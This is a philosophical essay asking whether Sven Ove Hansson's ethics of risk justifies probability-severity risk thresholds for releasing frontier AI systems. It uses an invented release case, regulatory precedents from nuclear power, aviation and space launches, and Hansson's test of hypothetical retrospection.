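# Probability, severity and harm to third parties: does Hansson's ethics of risk justify risk thresholds for frontier AI?

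## Risk to others as probability and severity: where the question comes from

The ethics of risk is the branch of moral philosophy that deals with acts that might harm someone but probably will not, such as driving through a town or running a chemical plant near one. An act is a risk imposition when the chance of harm falls on someone other than the person acting. Moral theories developed mostly around acts with known results, and philosophers tended to leave chance to decision theory, the study of rational choice under uncertainty. Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher who has published on risk since the early 1990s, objects to that division of labour. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), he argues that it matters morally who takes a risk, who bears it and whether they consented, and that a calculation from probabilities and outcomes leaves this out.

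When developers release a powerful AI model, they impose risks, some of which fall on third parties, meaning people who neither developed the system nor use it but are exposed to harm from it. Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, divides the people involved in a risk into those exposed to it, those who benefit and those who make the decisions, though one person can have several of these roles. A third party to an AI release is exposed to the risk and has no part in the decision, but may benefit.

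At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made public commitments about such risks. According to AGORA's archived copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they promised to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable", and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments cover frontier systems, meaning general-purpose AI models or products at or near the highest capability available at the time.

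What would make it right to release a system whose risk to strangers is just under such a threshold? One answer comes from the ethics of risk, through work on self-driving cars. On what we can call the probability-severity view, we should judge an act's risk to others by the probability and severity of the harm together. A numerical example makes it easier to see whether this view can support a fixed limit.

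### An invented release decision

Suppose a developer must decide whether to release a finished frontier system. The developer estimates that release would add 1 in 10,000 to the chance that an attack kills 1,000 third parties within a year. The case and its figures are invented, but people in the field do discuss probabilities of this size. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a company that accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon by following a system's instructions.

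Multiplying the two numbers gives the expected harm:

1/10,000 × 1,000 deaths = 0.1 deaths a year.

That is an average, and no actual year would match it. On these figures, one such release in 10,000 would add a thousand deaths and the rest would add none.

Dividing the 0.1 deaths among 8 billion people gives an individual risk (the yearly probability that the activity kills a given person) of about 1.25 in 100 billion. This assumes that the attack is equally likely to strike anyone alive. If it could strike only one city of a million people, each resident would face a risk of 1 in 10 million, 8,000 times the world average, but the expected harm would still be 0.1 deaths. Safety engineers also use societal risk, the yearly probability that an activity kills at least a given number of people in one event. The release adds 1 in 10,000 to the societal risk for a thousand deaths or more.

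These figures are all additions to the existing danger. If the chance of such an attack without the release were also 1 in 10,000, the release would double it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) defines marginal risk as the difference between a risk and a chosen baseline, and the choice of baseline can change the answer a good deal. In the invented case, the baseline is the same world without the release.

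### Three things people mean by "risk"

The size of the risk in this case can be correctly stated in at least three ways. Hansson's *Risk*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2007, revised 2022), lists the probability of an unwanted event as the oldest quantitative meaning of the word. In that sense the risk is 1 in 10,000, and it would be the same if the attack killed only one person.

Another usage equates risk with expected harm. For one possible event this is the probability times some measure of severity, usually deaths. For several possible outcomes it is the sum

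p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ,

where each p is an outcome's probability and each s its severity. Mathematicians have calculated expectation values since the 17th century, but the habit of calling them "risk" is recent. Hansson's entry traces it to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, an influential study of nuclear reactors also known as WASH-1400. It is now the standard technical meaning in many disciplines, and some risk analysts regard it as the only correct one.

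Law and technical standards use a third formula. Article 3(2) of the EU AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 3*, defines risk as the "combination" of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. The wording is almost identical to that in ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), known as Guide 51, which two international standards bodies publish for people who draft safety standards. It was already in the guide's 1999 edition, which Electropedia's *risk* (2013) cites. According to a note in Guide 51, the probability covers exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of the hazardous event and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. For the invented release, it would depend on whether anyone with bad intentions gets to use the system, whether they then attack, and whether defenders could stop them or treat the victims in time.

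The legal definition calls risk a "combination" of probability and severity but doesn't specify how to combine them, so multiplication is only one possible reading. Suppose one release adds a 1 in 10 chance of a single death, another a 1 in 10,000 chance of a thousand deaths, and a third a 1 in 10 million chance of a million deaths. Each has an expected harm of 0.1 deaths, so the three risks are equal if risk is probability multiplied by severity. A reader who instead keeps probability and severity as a pair can treat the third risk as worse than the others, or as too remote to plan for, and still satisfy the definition.

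In practice, writers move from calling risk a combination of probability and severity to calling it their product without comment. Ziosi and colleagues report that safety-critical industries express the extent of harm as "severity x likelihood". *Ethical Decision-Making for Self-Driving Vehicles* quotes the ISO definition and then, after an "or", gives the product of collision probability and estimated harm, as though the choice made no difference. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades the safety policies of AI companies, awards marks for stating risk tolerance as a "product" of the two quantities. Multiplication is a substantive moral rule, because it lets a thousandfold fall in probability offset a thousandfold rise in deaths. It may be the right rule, but neither the AI Act's definition nor Guide 51's contains it.

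### Limits on risk and limits on capability

A risk threshold is a limit, set in advance, on the probability and severity of harm that a company or regulator will accept. Koessler and colleagues cite the British nuclear industry, where the risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million.

Whether a system meets a risk threshold can depend on how the threshold combines probability and severity. If a rule caps the expected harm of any release at one death a year, the invented system passes easily, with 0.1. If a rule instead allows no more than a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of any event that kills a thousand people, the same system fails, because its chance of causing one is ten times the limit. Koessler and colleagues find that regulators more often set several pairs of probability and severity than a single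 expected value, at least for deaths.

According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), AI developers' safety frameworks most often use capability thresholds instead. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which set safeguards become necessary. For example, a company would test whether a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and apply the safeguards if it can. The test substitutes for an estimate of risk but leaves out much that the estimate would need, such as how many people want to mount an attack, how competent they are, and how well society has prepared. Its advantage is that evaluators can measure a model's abilities far more easily than the chance of a thousand deaths.

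### A sentence about road traffic

The claim that an act redistributes risk according to both probability and severity comes from a paper about driving, *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2022). Krügel and Uhl objected that ethicists had concentrated on versions of the trolley problem, in which a crash is certain and the only choice is whom to hit. That approach, they wrote, "sets accident probability to one and solely discusses accident severity". Engineers, meanwhile, had worked on making accidents less likely, regardless of who might be in the other car. In their view, both groups overlooked that any manoeuvre in ordinary traffic "constitutes a redistribution of risks", and that this redistribution is "a function of both accident probability and accident severity". They then surveyed how Germans would want a self-driving car to distribute those risks. The published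 version (Krügel and Uhl, 2024) repeats the claim with little change beyond replacing "accident" with "collision".

The sentence is theirs, not Hansson's, and has no citation in either version. Just before it, the 2022 paper cites Hansson for the historical point that scholars had assigned risk to decision theory and left ethics to deal with actual harm. It cites Hansson again near the end for the idea that imposing a risk might be acceptable if a consensus supports it. The 2024 version goes further and credits Hansson's encyclopedia entry with the view that contract theories, which base morality on agreement, may be the most promising approach. That reading is generous, because Hansson writes only that such theories "may appear somewhat more promising" than their rivals, and then concludes that neither actual nor hypothetical consensus is workable as a test.

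Hansson suggests in the entry that it may be useful to stop describing risks by their probability and severity and to look instead at the acts of taking and imposing them. These acts have other morally relevant features, such as the intentions behind them and the way risks and benefits are distributed. The probability-severity view therefore starts from Hansson's complaint that ethics has neglected risk, but its content comes from other sources.

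Krügel and Uhl did not apply it to the release of an AI system. In their traffic scenes, a car drives between two others. If it moves left, the people on the right become safer and the people on the left less safe, so the move literally redistributes risk. In the hypothetical release case, nobody becomes less likely to die in the attack. The release imposes a new risk on strangers, and the harm depends on a human attacker's decision, whereas in traffic it depends on the distance between cars.

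The framing still appeals for AI because the imbalance that Krügel and Uhl disliked in ethicists also exists in AI. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies setting capability thresholds seemed to consider mostly whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, and much less how likely that harm was. One framework graded in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* described severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gave no probability for any specific risk. It scored 0% on the criterion that requires numbers for both severity and probability.

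### From description to permission

Krügel and Uhl make the descriptive claim that acts shift risk between people and that this risk has two dimensions, probability and severity. A developer could accept this claim and still not know whether to release a system. The normative claim is that a release is acceptable if its risk is below a certain threshold. Anyone who draws that conclusion from the descriptive claim must also choose the threshold and show that nothing besides probability and severity could make a release below it wrong.

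Guide 51 separates risk analysis, which estimates the size of a risk, from risk evaluation, which then determines whether the risk exceeds the tolerable level. The guide ties that level to "the current values of society". Hansson draws a similar distinction between risks that people accept and risks that are acceptable. The most common proposals for a level below which a lethal risk is of no concern are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. Hansson reports them as facts about what people accept, without claiming that people are right to accept such risks.

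In the invented case, the distinction is easy to overlook because the risk is so small. If each person's risk of 1.25 in 100 billion recurred every year for 80 years, it would add up to 1 in a billion, a level which, Hansson grants, most people would not treat as a high priority. To conclude from this that the developer may go ahead is to commit what Hansson (2004), in *Fallacies of risk*, calls the sheer size fallacy. In the extract that Curry (2013) reprints in a blog post, also titled *Fallacies of risk*, the fallacy runs roughly as follows: people accept risk X, risk Y is smaller than X, so people should accept Y. The conclusion does not follow, because people may have accepted X for reasons that do not apply to Y, such as having chosen X or gained something by it.

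A weaker normative claim is easily confused with the one about acceptability. A threshold can serve only as a ceiling, so that every release above it is wrong but a release below it may still be wrong for other reasons. The Seoul commitments are most naturally read as setting a ceiling. A developer who says "we are under the threshold, so we may release" is treating the threshold as a licence, which requires much more justification.

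Advocates of risk thresholds hold that developers or regulators should decide in advance how probable and how severe a harm they will accept, and use that decision to guide releases. Hansson holds that a person may be exposed to a risk only as part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage, so a low risk estimate alone does not justify exposing her. Under theories of rights and consent, which start from the claims of the people exposed, a developer needs a justification for imposing even a slight chance of death on someone who never agreed to it.

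## The case for thresholds that combine probability and severity

People who defend risk thresholds for AI mostly write about regulation, and they seldom spell out the moral argument behind their proposals. In steps, it goes roughly like this:

1. A developer who releases a frontier system puts third parties at risk.
2. The probability of harm and its severity both count morally, so a developer who considers only one of them will misjudge what the release does to other people.
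3. Third parties can neither protect themselves from the risk nor bargain with the developer over it.
4. Developers gain from releasing their systems, which biases their judgement of how much risk is acceptable. Limits fixed in advance restrain that bias.
5. Therefore, risk thresholds should bind developers.

Krügel and Uhl's framing covers only the claims that acts shift risk onto others and that both probability and severity matter. It doesn't include the further claims, about how markets and companies work, that strangers are helpless and that developers judge their own risks too leniently. Someone could accept the framing and reject these further claims, perhaps because she thinks competition and reputation keep developers careful enough.

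The conclusion also depends on thresholds working better than other protections. A government could instead let developers release what they like and make them pay for any harm afterwards. Supporters of thresholds can reasonably reply that, at least for large disasters, payment can't help people who have already died, and the developer may not have the money.

Third parties seem helpless in the invented case. A pedestrian can wait for a car to pass, but a resident of the attacked city would not know that the release had changed her risk, and could do little about it if she did. She has no contract with the developer that she could refuse to sign. Experts seem to think that others have the duty to act. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study (a survey that polls experts over several rounds), 272 respondents assigned primary accountability for most AI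 risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. This is evidence about who ought to act, but only indirect evidence about who is able to.

### Five reasons for thresholds and four against

Koessler and colleagues give the best-developed defence of risk thresholds for AI, drawing on practice in older industries. They begin with the fact that a company does not bear the harm it does to strangers. A risk threshold limits that harm directly, whereas a limit on computing power or on a model's abilities may restrict a harmless model.

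Thresholds also let a company compare very different dangers in a single unit, such as expected deaths. Without a common unit, it might spend heavily to reduce expected deaths from biological attacks to 0.1 a year while leaving those from cyberattacks at 10. Koessler and colleagues concede that a company could get this benefit from estimates alone. But nobody has to act on an estimate unless a threshold ties it to a decision.

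Their next reason, which matters most for the moral argument, is that thresholds may prevent motivated reasoning. Suppose the developer in the invented case has paid for the training and announced a launch date, and then receives the estimate of 1 in 10,000. Without a written limit, the developer will probably find that risk acceptable, and might have accepted 1 in 1,000 too. Vague limits leave the same freedom. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) gives the example of "meaningful uplift" towards a biological weapon, which names a real concern but is too imprecise to enforce consistently.

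Finally, thresholds should remain useful as safety measures change. A regulator who sets one doesn't have to prescribe today's measures, and companies can look for cheaper or better ones. But the regulator has to check the companies' risk estimates, and may have to produce its own.

A fixed threshold protects against motivated reasoning less than it seems to, because a company that can no longer change the limit can still bias its estimate of the risk. Koessler and colleagues raise this objection and suggest bringing in outside assessors, or splitting the question so that no single assessor controls the answer. For biological attacks, separate people would estimate how much the system helps with each stage, from conceiving the attack to acquiring, multiplying and releasing the agent. This would make it harder to bias the result, though somebody would still have to choose the stages and the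 assessors.

Koessler and colleagues think the main objection to thresholds is that the estimates are unreliable. They also consider the objection that AI, like electricity, has so many uses that its makers can't foresee all the consequences or be held responsible for them. They think this shows only that regulators must specify which harms count. In their view, thresholds are most defensible where a single event does great damage and no downstream company can be held accountable instead. The invented attack could well be such an event.

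Finally, it is hard to decide how much risk is acceptable, since the answer depends on the value of a life, the claims of future generations and how cautious to be under uncertainty. Proponents of thresholds reply that companies already make this decision implicitly every time they release a system. The difficulty therefore exists with or without thresholds, and a threshold at least makes the decision explicit.

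### Informing a decision without determining it

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds mainly to help choose capability thresholds, which the companies can actually test. They also recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them. For example, if a risk estimate exceeded a threshold, the company might have to run more tests or notify its board or a regulator, who could have a veto.

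They would rely on thresholds more if risk estimates improved, so their caution is mostly about measurement. But they also allow a company to keep a capability threshold that seems too lax given its own risk estimates, if the capability brings substantial benefits or the company has good reason to distrust the estimates. A developer eager to release a model can usually find one of these reasons. Thresholds that only inform decisions therefore restrain self-serving judgement much less than the moral argument requires.

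The newest proposal stops at the same point. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, want common minimum thresholds for all frontier companies, because a company with weak limits puts pressure on its rivals to weaken theirs. For misuse, they take expected harm as the common unit. For each route of attack, they calculate

expected harm = N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts a year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds and h the harm from a success. They then subtract the harm expected without AI and add up the routes. In the invented case, the release raises N × P by 1 in 10,000, and h is 1,000 deaths.

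Anterola and colleagues found the evidence on biological misuse too thin to support a numerical estimate. They did estimate expected harm from cyberattacks, using inputs they describe as illustrative. Yet the lowest trigger they propose is based on a test of whether a model can complete a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish. They write that this trigger would stand even if the expected-harm figures changed, so the calculation helps explain why the test matters but does not set the limit.

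### Limits in older industries

Supporters of thresholds can point out that other dangerous industries have used numerical limits for decades. According to Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk in nuclear power, aviation, food and pharmaceuticals, and companies must show that they meet it. However, the limits differ considerably in what they measure.

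Koessler and colleagues report that in US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing" should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The regulator fixes the severity, in effect the loss of the aircraft, and limits only the probability. Most of the people the rule protects are on board and chose to fly, so the rule is an awkward model for risks to third parties.

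British nuclear regulation is closer, since it protects people who happen to live near a plant. It uses the two thresholds mentioned earlier, yearly individual risks of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) explains in *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) that its inspectors normally consider a hypothetical person who is more exposed than anyone else, such as someone living at the site boundary. If that person is safe enough, everyone else is too.

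Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) treats a risk between the two lines as tolerable only if it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), according to its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*. The operator must keep reducing the risk until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it gains. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has no formula for "grossly", but for high risks its inspectors start from a factor of ten, which comes from evidence to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. An operator would then have to adopt a measure that averts £1 million of expected harm unless it cost more than about £10 million.

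Critics of ALARP say that it is vague and makes people too cautious, and the British government is now changing it. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* listed risk aversion among the causes of high cost and delay in the nuclear industry. The taskforce recommended dropping the test of gross disproportion and asking only whether a measure is proportionate to the risk, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*. The government is adopting all of the taskforce's recommendations and expects to finish the reforms by the end of 2027, as Nuclear Engineering International reported in *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*.

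The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial space launches, uses a third kind of limit, on the expected number of casualties among the public as a whole. Until 2016 it allowed 30 expected casualties per million launches from each of three hazards: debris, toxic release and the blast wave from an explosion. In *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016), the FAA replaced the three limits with a single limit of 100 per million launches for all three hazards combined.

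The overall threshold was much looser for many launches, although Koessler and colleagues describe it as about the same because the three old limits of 30 in a million add up to 90 in a million. *Waiver of Acceptable Risk Restriction for Launch*, the FAA's notice on a Falcon 9 launch, put the expected casualties from debris at up to 86 in a million and those from the other two hazards at practically zero. That launch needed a waiver under the old rule but would have passed under the new one, because the merger more than tripled the limit on debris. A company that merged its limits on biological attacks and cyberattacks could loosen them in the same way without appearing to change the total.

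The FAA also rounds to one significant figure, so 149 in a million counts as 1 in 10,000. ACTA, a risk analysis firm, objected that this raised the limit by half. The FAA replied that the calculations were too uncertain for the difference to be meaningful. Before one launch of the Delta II rocket, which had already flown 227 times, valid methods gave probabilities of failure ranging from under 2% to over 4%. Estimates for a new AI system, without such a record, are unlikely to agree more closely.

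The FAA has kept a separate limit for individuals alongside the collective limit. The *Safety criteria* in force in August 2026 (as given in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations) allow no more than 0.0001 expected casualties among the public per launch, and no more than a 1 in a million chance that any particular member of the public becomes a casualty.

### Where the numbers come from

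None of this explains why the threshold should be 1 in a million. Koessler and colleagues find that regulators have set their thresholds in three main ways.

One way to set a threshold is to look at revealed preferences, the risks that people accept in ordinary life. British regulators have considered the risks that people take when they drive, for example. But drivers choose to drive and benefit from it, so their behaviour reveals little about what risks they would let a stranger impose on them. For some uses of AI, there is also no behaviour to study. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) gives the examples of emergency response and urgent medical triage, where society has no agreed failure rate for AI and no accident record from which to derive one. It proposes that regulators start a public deliberation to reach a consensus.

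Most regulators have copied other industries or countries. The FAA, for example, took its original launch limit mainly from the US Air Force, which raised its own limit in 2010 after more than 5,000 launches. NASA revised its limit the same year, and the FAA later followed both.

A regulator that copies a threshold benefits from other people's experience, but copying can make a number look better supported than it is. If ten agencies use 1 in a million, nine of them may have copied it from the tenth. Agencies can also disagree about the same technology. Behrens and Özcan report that the French limit on the yearly probability of reactor failure is ten times stricter than the American one. For accidents with many deaths, the differences between regulators are far larger. The benefits and dangers of AI may also be too different from those of reactors or rockets for a borrowed number to fit.

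The remaining way is cost-benefit analysis, which Koessler and colleagues think may be necessary for AI because no other industry offers comparable benefits. Few regulators have done it systematically. Shipping regulators calculated aviation's benefit per death, using company revenue as the measure of benefit, and applied that ratio to ships. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI, since a scientific discovery may help millions of people who never pay the developer. Cost-benefit analysis also requires putting a price on a human life, and Ziosi and colleagues add that it is poorly suited to safety-critical decisions under high uncertainty and handles public goods and unquantifiable harms badly.

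Each of these methods yields a number that a developer could treat as binding. The moral argument for thresholds is that strangers are helpless and developers are biased. That supports having a limit, but it would support one ten times higher or lower equally well, so it can't determine which number to use.

### The invented release under these rules

How the invented release fares, with its 0.1 expected deaths a year, depends on the limit and on who might be attacked.

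| Limit | Who is at risk | Risk from the release | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual risk: 1 in a million a year | Everyone alive, equally | 1.25 in 100 billion | Passes by a factor of 80,000 |
| Individual risk: 1 in a million a year | One city of a million people | 1 in 10 million | Passes by a factor of 10 |
| Individual risk: 1 in a million a year | One town of 50,000 people | 2 in a million | Exceeds the limit twofold |
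| Expected casualties: 1 in 10,000 per launch | The public as a whole | At least 0.1 | Exceeds the limit a thousandfold |

If everyone is equally at risk, the risk from the release is far below the lower nuclear line. As the consultancy Risktec summarises ALARP, risks in this broadly acceptable region need no further reduction, so the developer would have nothing more to do.

Suppose the developer applies the cost test anyway and values a life at 10 million dollars, a figure stipulated here for the arithmetic. The expected harm is then worth

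0.1 deaths × $10 million = $1 million a year.

A safeguard that removed the entire risk would be worth up to $1 million a year, and one that halved it up to $500,000. ONR's factor of ten, which is meant for much higher risks, would raise the ceiling for removing the whole risk to $10 million. If postponing the release cost $1 million a day, even that ceiling would justify only ten days of further testing.

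A supporter of thresholds can be content with this, because the release adds an average of one death every ten years in a population of 8 billion, and a rule strict enough to forbid it would also forbid many ordinary products. The developer also learns that any safeguard that removes the risk for less than $1 million a year is clearly worth buying.

The release passes by a factor of 80,000 because the harm is divided by the population of the world, and that should worry the supporter. By the same arithmetic, a developer could release a system expected to kill 8,000 people every year, and the average person's risk would only just reach 1 in a million. Near a nuclear plant, a limit on individual risk also limits the total harm, because only so many people live nearby. A frontier system has no site boundary, and its developer can't tell in advance which city an attacker will choose, so it is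 hard to identify the most exposed person. The world average is a poor substitute for that person's risk.

A further problem with borrowing from nuclear safety is that ONR does not use its numerical framework for security. Respondents to the consultation on HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, the document that extended the British scheme beyond nuclear power, accepted its framework as universally applicable. But an "intelligent adversary" acts deliberately, and such threats do not lend themselves to numerical estimates, so ONR judges them qualitatively, by considering who might attack and how attractive and vulnerable the targets are. The invented harm is a deliberate attack, so the regulator whose method the developer has borrowed would not apply it to this case.

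I think the result counts against relying on individual risk alone. It is a much weaker objection to thresholds in general, because a regulator can add a collective limit, as the FAA does. Under the FAA's figure, the developer would have to reduce the probability of the attack from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 million before release.

Koessler and colleagues accept that greater benefits can justify a higher threshold, so the developer might argue that a frontier system should have a higher limit than a single rocket launch because it does far more good. But this release would need a limit a thousand times higher than the one for rockets, and the case for that limit would depend entirely on an estimate of the system's benefits. If the developer makes that estimate after learning the risk, the limit is no longer fixed in advance.

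## Hansson's own test for exposing others to risk

A regulator who applies an individual or collective limit measures the risk and checks whether it is small enough. Hansson would also require a developer who wants to release a frontier system to justify the release to each person it endangers.

### What a probability calculation leaves out

In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Hansson uses an example to show that the moral difference between two acts need not appear in a calculation of probabilities. One person drops a brick from a high building onto a person below, and another drops a brick from the same building without checking whether anybody is there. Even if the first person has such poor aim that both bricks are equally likely to kill, the first act is attempted murder and the second is recklessness.

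A defender of the calculation can reply that this describes the outcomes too crudely. If a murder counts as a worse outcome than a fatal accident, the calculation does account for intention. Hansson concedes that we could define outcomes broadly enough to include intentions and violations of rights. But he thinks the calculation would still omit the moral significance of taking the risk, since that isn't a property of any outcome. If the careless person's brick lands on an empty pavement, nobody is hurt, but he still should not have dropped it.

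The developer in the invented case is closer to the careless person, because the attacker, not the developer, means to kill. Two developers could release systems with the same 1 in 10,000 risk and deserve different judgements if one had spent months looking for ways to reduce that risk and the other had never looked.

Expected harm also ignores how a risk falls on different people. Suppose we must either expose one person to a 0.9 probability of death or expose each of a hundred people to a 0.01 probability. The expected harms are

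1 × 0.9 = 0.9 deaths and 100 × 0.01 = 1 death,

so a rule that minimises expected harm requires us to expose the one person. Hansson thinks it is reasonable to prefer the other option, because then nobody faces almost certain death for the sake of the rest.

In that example, the fairer option adds only a tenth of an expected death. In a harder case from 2004, Hansson imagines a gas leak at a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only available repairman, who will die with probability 0.9, or release the gas, which exposes 10,000 neighbours to a 0.001 probability of death each. Releasing the gas would kill ten people on average. Hansson claims only that a rational manager may refuse to send the repairman, and the example can't support much more, because the manager would have trouble defending about nine extra expected deaths to the neighbours. The examples make it plausible that fairness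 counts, but they don't establish how many extra deaths it can justify.

Hansson thinks expected harm is a good guide for some decisions. Suppose a country expects 300 road deaths a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. There are so many accidents that chance largely evens out, and the law will save about a hundred people a year. Chance doesn't even out for a single rare event like the invented attack, because no developer will make anything like 10,000 releases. Hansson allows that a government could group rare decisions together and minimise expected deaths across the group. But some harms, such as a nuclear war, are too large to even out across any group of decisions.

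The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* notes that the orthodox advice is still to maximise expected utility, the probability-weighted average of how good the outcomes are. Erman and Möller (2018), in *The Interdependence of Risk and Moral Theory*, also defend a limited use of expected values, for situations that don't differ in who chose the risk or who intended it. That roughly describes a developer choosing between two safeguards for the same model that would protect the same people, but not a developer deciding whether to expose those people to the risk at all.

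### From a right against risk to an equitable system

In ordinary morality, one person's gain doesn't cancel another's loss. I may not take ten pounds from you just because a stranger would get more pleasure from it. In *Hypothetical Retrospection* (2007), Hansson expresses this as a prima facie right not to have other people damage your health or property, which stronger considerations can override. He then extends the right to cover the risk of damage.

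The extended right has to give way much more often. Anyone who drives through a town makes its pedestrians slightly less safe, and smoke from a chimney adds to the neighbours' risk of lung disease. Steigleder, in *Risk and Rights*, also finds an unqualified right against risk implausible, because modern technology constantly links our actions to risks for others. Hansson's "exemption problem" is the question of when the right gives way. He adds that an overridden right does not disappear, so the people exposed may still have a claim to a warning or compensation, for example.

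Hansson approaches the exemption problem by proposing a rule, finding a case that it gets wrong, and repairing it. Slightly reworded, his rules say that we may expose a person to a risk only if:

1. A greater benefit outweighs the risk, no matter who gets the benefit. This would allow a factory to pollute its neighbourhood for the good of the Swedish economy, even though the neighbours bear all of the health risk and get little of the money.
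2. A greater benefit to that person outweighs the risk. This would let any resident of Stockholm stop strangers from driving there, since their driving is of no use to her.
3. Either rule 2 allows it, or several people run the same risk under a system whose benefits to her outweigh it. Drivers can now endanger one another, but people can't exchange one kind of risk for another.
4. The risk belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. She may live near a factory whose product she never buys, while people elsewhere live near the factory that makes what she does buy. But this rule also permits a society in which a lower class does all the dangerous work and is barely better off than it would be outside society.
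5. The risk belongs to an *equitable* social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage.

Hansson calls the fifth rule a preliminary proposal that still needs specifying. In his encyclopedia entry, he adds that we can require such a system to remove or compensate for inequalities caused by disease and disability.

The invented release does well under rule 1, passing if its total benefits exceed $1 million a year (with a life valued at $10 million, as before). Under rule 2, one non-user who gains nothing from the release could stop it. Rule 3 doesn't help the developer, because the non-user shares the risk with everyone else but still gets no benefit. Rules 4 and 5 are more flexible, since the developer can point to other things the non-user gains from living in a society that allows such releases.

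Rule 5 also changes what the developer has to prove. The developer has to show why it is acceptable to expose a particular person, whom Hansson calls Ms. Smith, to the risk, whereas in standard risk analysis it would have to show that the risk is worth accepting.

### Judging the release after the attack

Hansson also objects that people tend to abandon reasoning from expected harm once an accident happens. A company whose plant has exploded seldom says that the explosion was an acceptable part of a policy that does more good than harm overall. It usually admits that it should have done more, or blames someone else. Hansson thinks that if hardly anyone is willing to use an argument after an accident, we should be suspicious of it beforehand.

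His remedy is hypothetical retrospection. For each option, the decision-maker imagines the ways events might develop and picks out those in which the choice would be hardest to defend. She then judges it from that point in the future, using her present values and only the information she had when she decided. If some option is morally acceptable from every such viewpoint, she should choose an option of that kind. If none is, she should choose the one whose worst judgement is least bad. In Hansson's notation, f(a, v) is the degree to which option a violates moral requirements as seen from viewpoint v, and she picks the a with the smallest value of

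max f(a, v), taken over all viewpoints v.

Hansson's test differs from avoiding regret. Someone who declines a risky investment may regret it when the shares rise, but the decision was right given what he knew at the time. The test also differs from preparing for the worst regardless of expense. Hansson imagines a factory owner who installs a fire alarm in a temporary building and never needs it. The owner can still defend the expense, because there might have been a fire. If there is a fire, he can also defend not having bought a far more expensive sprinkler system, because a fire was unlikely and the money had other uses. The test uses probabilities in arguments like these, not as fixed weights.

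Suppose a safeguard costing $3 million a year would remove all risk of the invented attack. Expected harm justifies spending only $1 million a year, so the developer skips it. If the attack then happened, the developer would have to tell the families of a thousand people that the safeguard cost three times as much as the expected value of their lives. If the developer buys the safeguard and no attack occurs, it is in the same position as the owner with the unused alarm. Retrospection therefore favours buying it. The answer would be much less clear if the safeguard meant delaying a medicine that would save thousands of people, because the developer would also have to imagine facing the patients who died waiting.

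Hansson argues that imagining a future situation concretely makes people take it more seriously and can change their conclusions, even though their values and information stay the same. That is plausible, but imagining an attack vividly can also make people give it too much weight. Hansson had no data on the method's use when he proposed it. He thought it might help people agree, because after an accident they mostly argue about who should have prevented it and rarely about what should have been done.

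The method also gives no rule for judging how bad a decision looks from a given viewpoint. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023) describes a version for machines and tests it on an automated library. To run it, the researchers had to supply a moral theory, either a list of forbidden actions or the aim of doing the most good for the most people. A developer also has to supply its own moral judgement, and if it wants to launch, it will probably imagine that it could defend the decision very well. So retrospection protects better against carelessness than against the motivated reasoning that thresholds are supposed to prevent.

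### Who is exposed, who gains and who decides

With the philosopher Hélène Hermansson, Hansson turned the three roles in a risk decision into a model for analysing relationships. An analyst asks whether the people exposed also benefit, whether they have a say, and whether the decision-maker profits from exposing them. In his later version, Hansson has the analyst look for troubling combinations of roles and then examine individual risks and benefits, their distribution, and the rights and power of those involved. In the invented case, the roles look like this:

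| Party | Exposed? | Benefits? | Decides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's managers | Yes, like everyone else | Yes, greatly | Yes |
| A user of the system | Yes | Yes | Only whether to use it |
| A non-user who buys cheaper goods because of it | Yes | A little | No |
| A non-user whom its benefits never reach | Yes | No | No |

The managers decide, and they also gain the most. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025), in *Ethical risk for AI*, apply the three roles to AI in general. They argue that anyone who depends on other people's decisions about an AI system, but has no power to make them, is at risk of being dominated by those people. Domination is a term from republican political theory, which is concerned with people subject to the power of others. The non-users in the table are in this position even if the developer is careful and the attack never happens. Douglas and colleagues hold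 the decision-makers responsible for the risks they impose, so a careful developer at least does part of what it owes.

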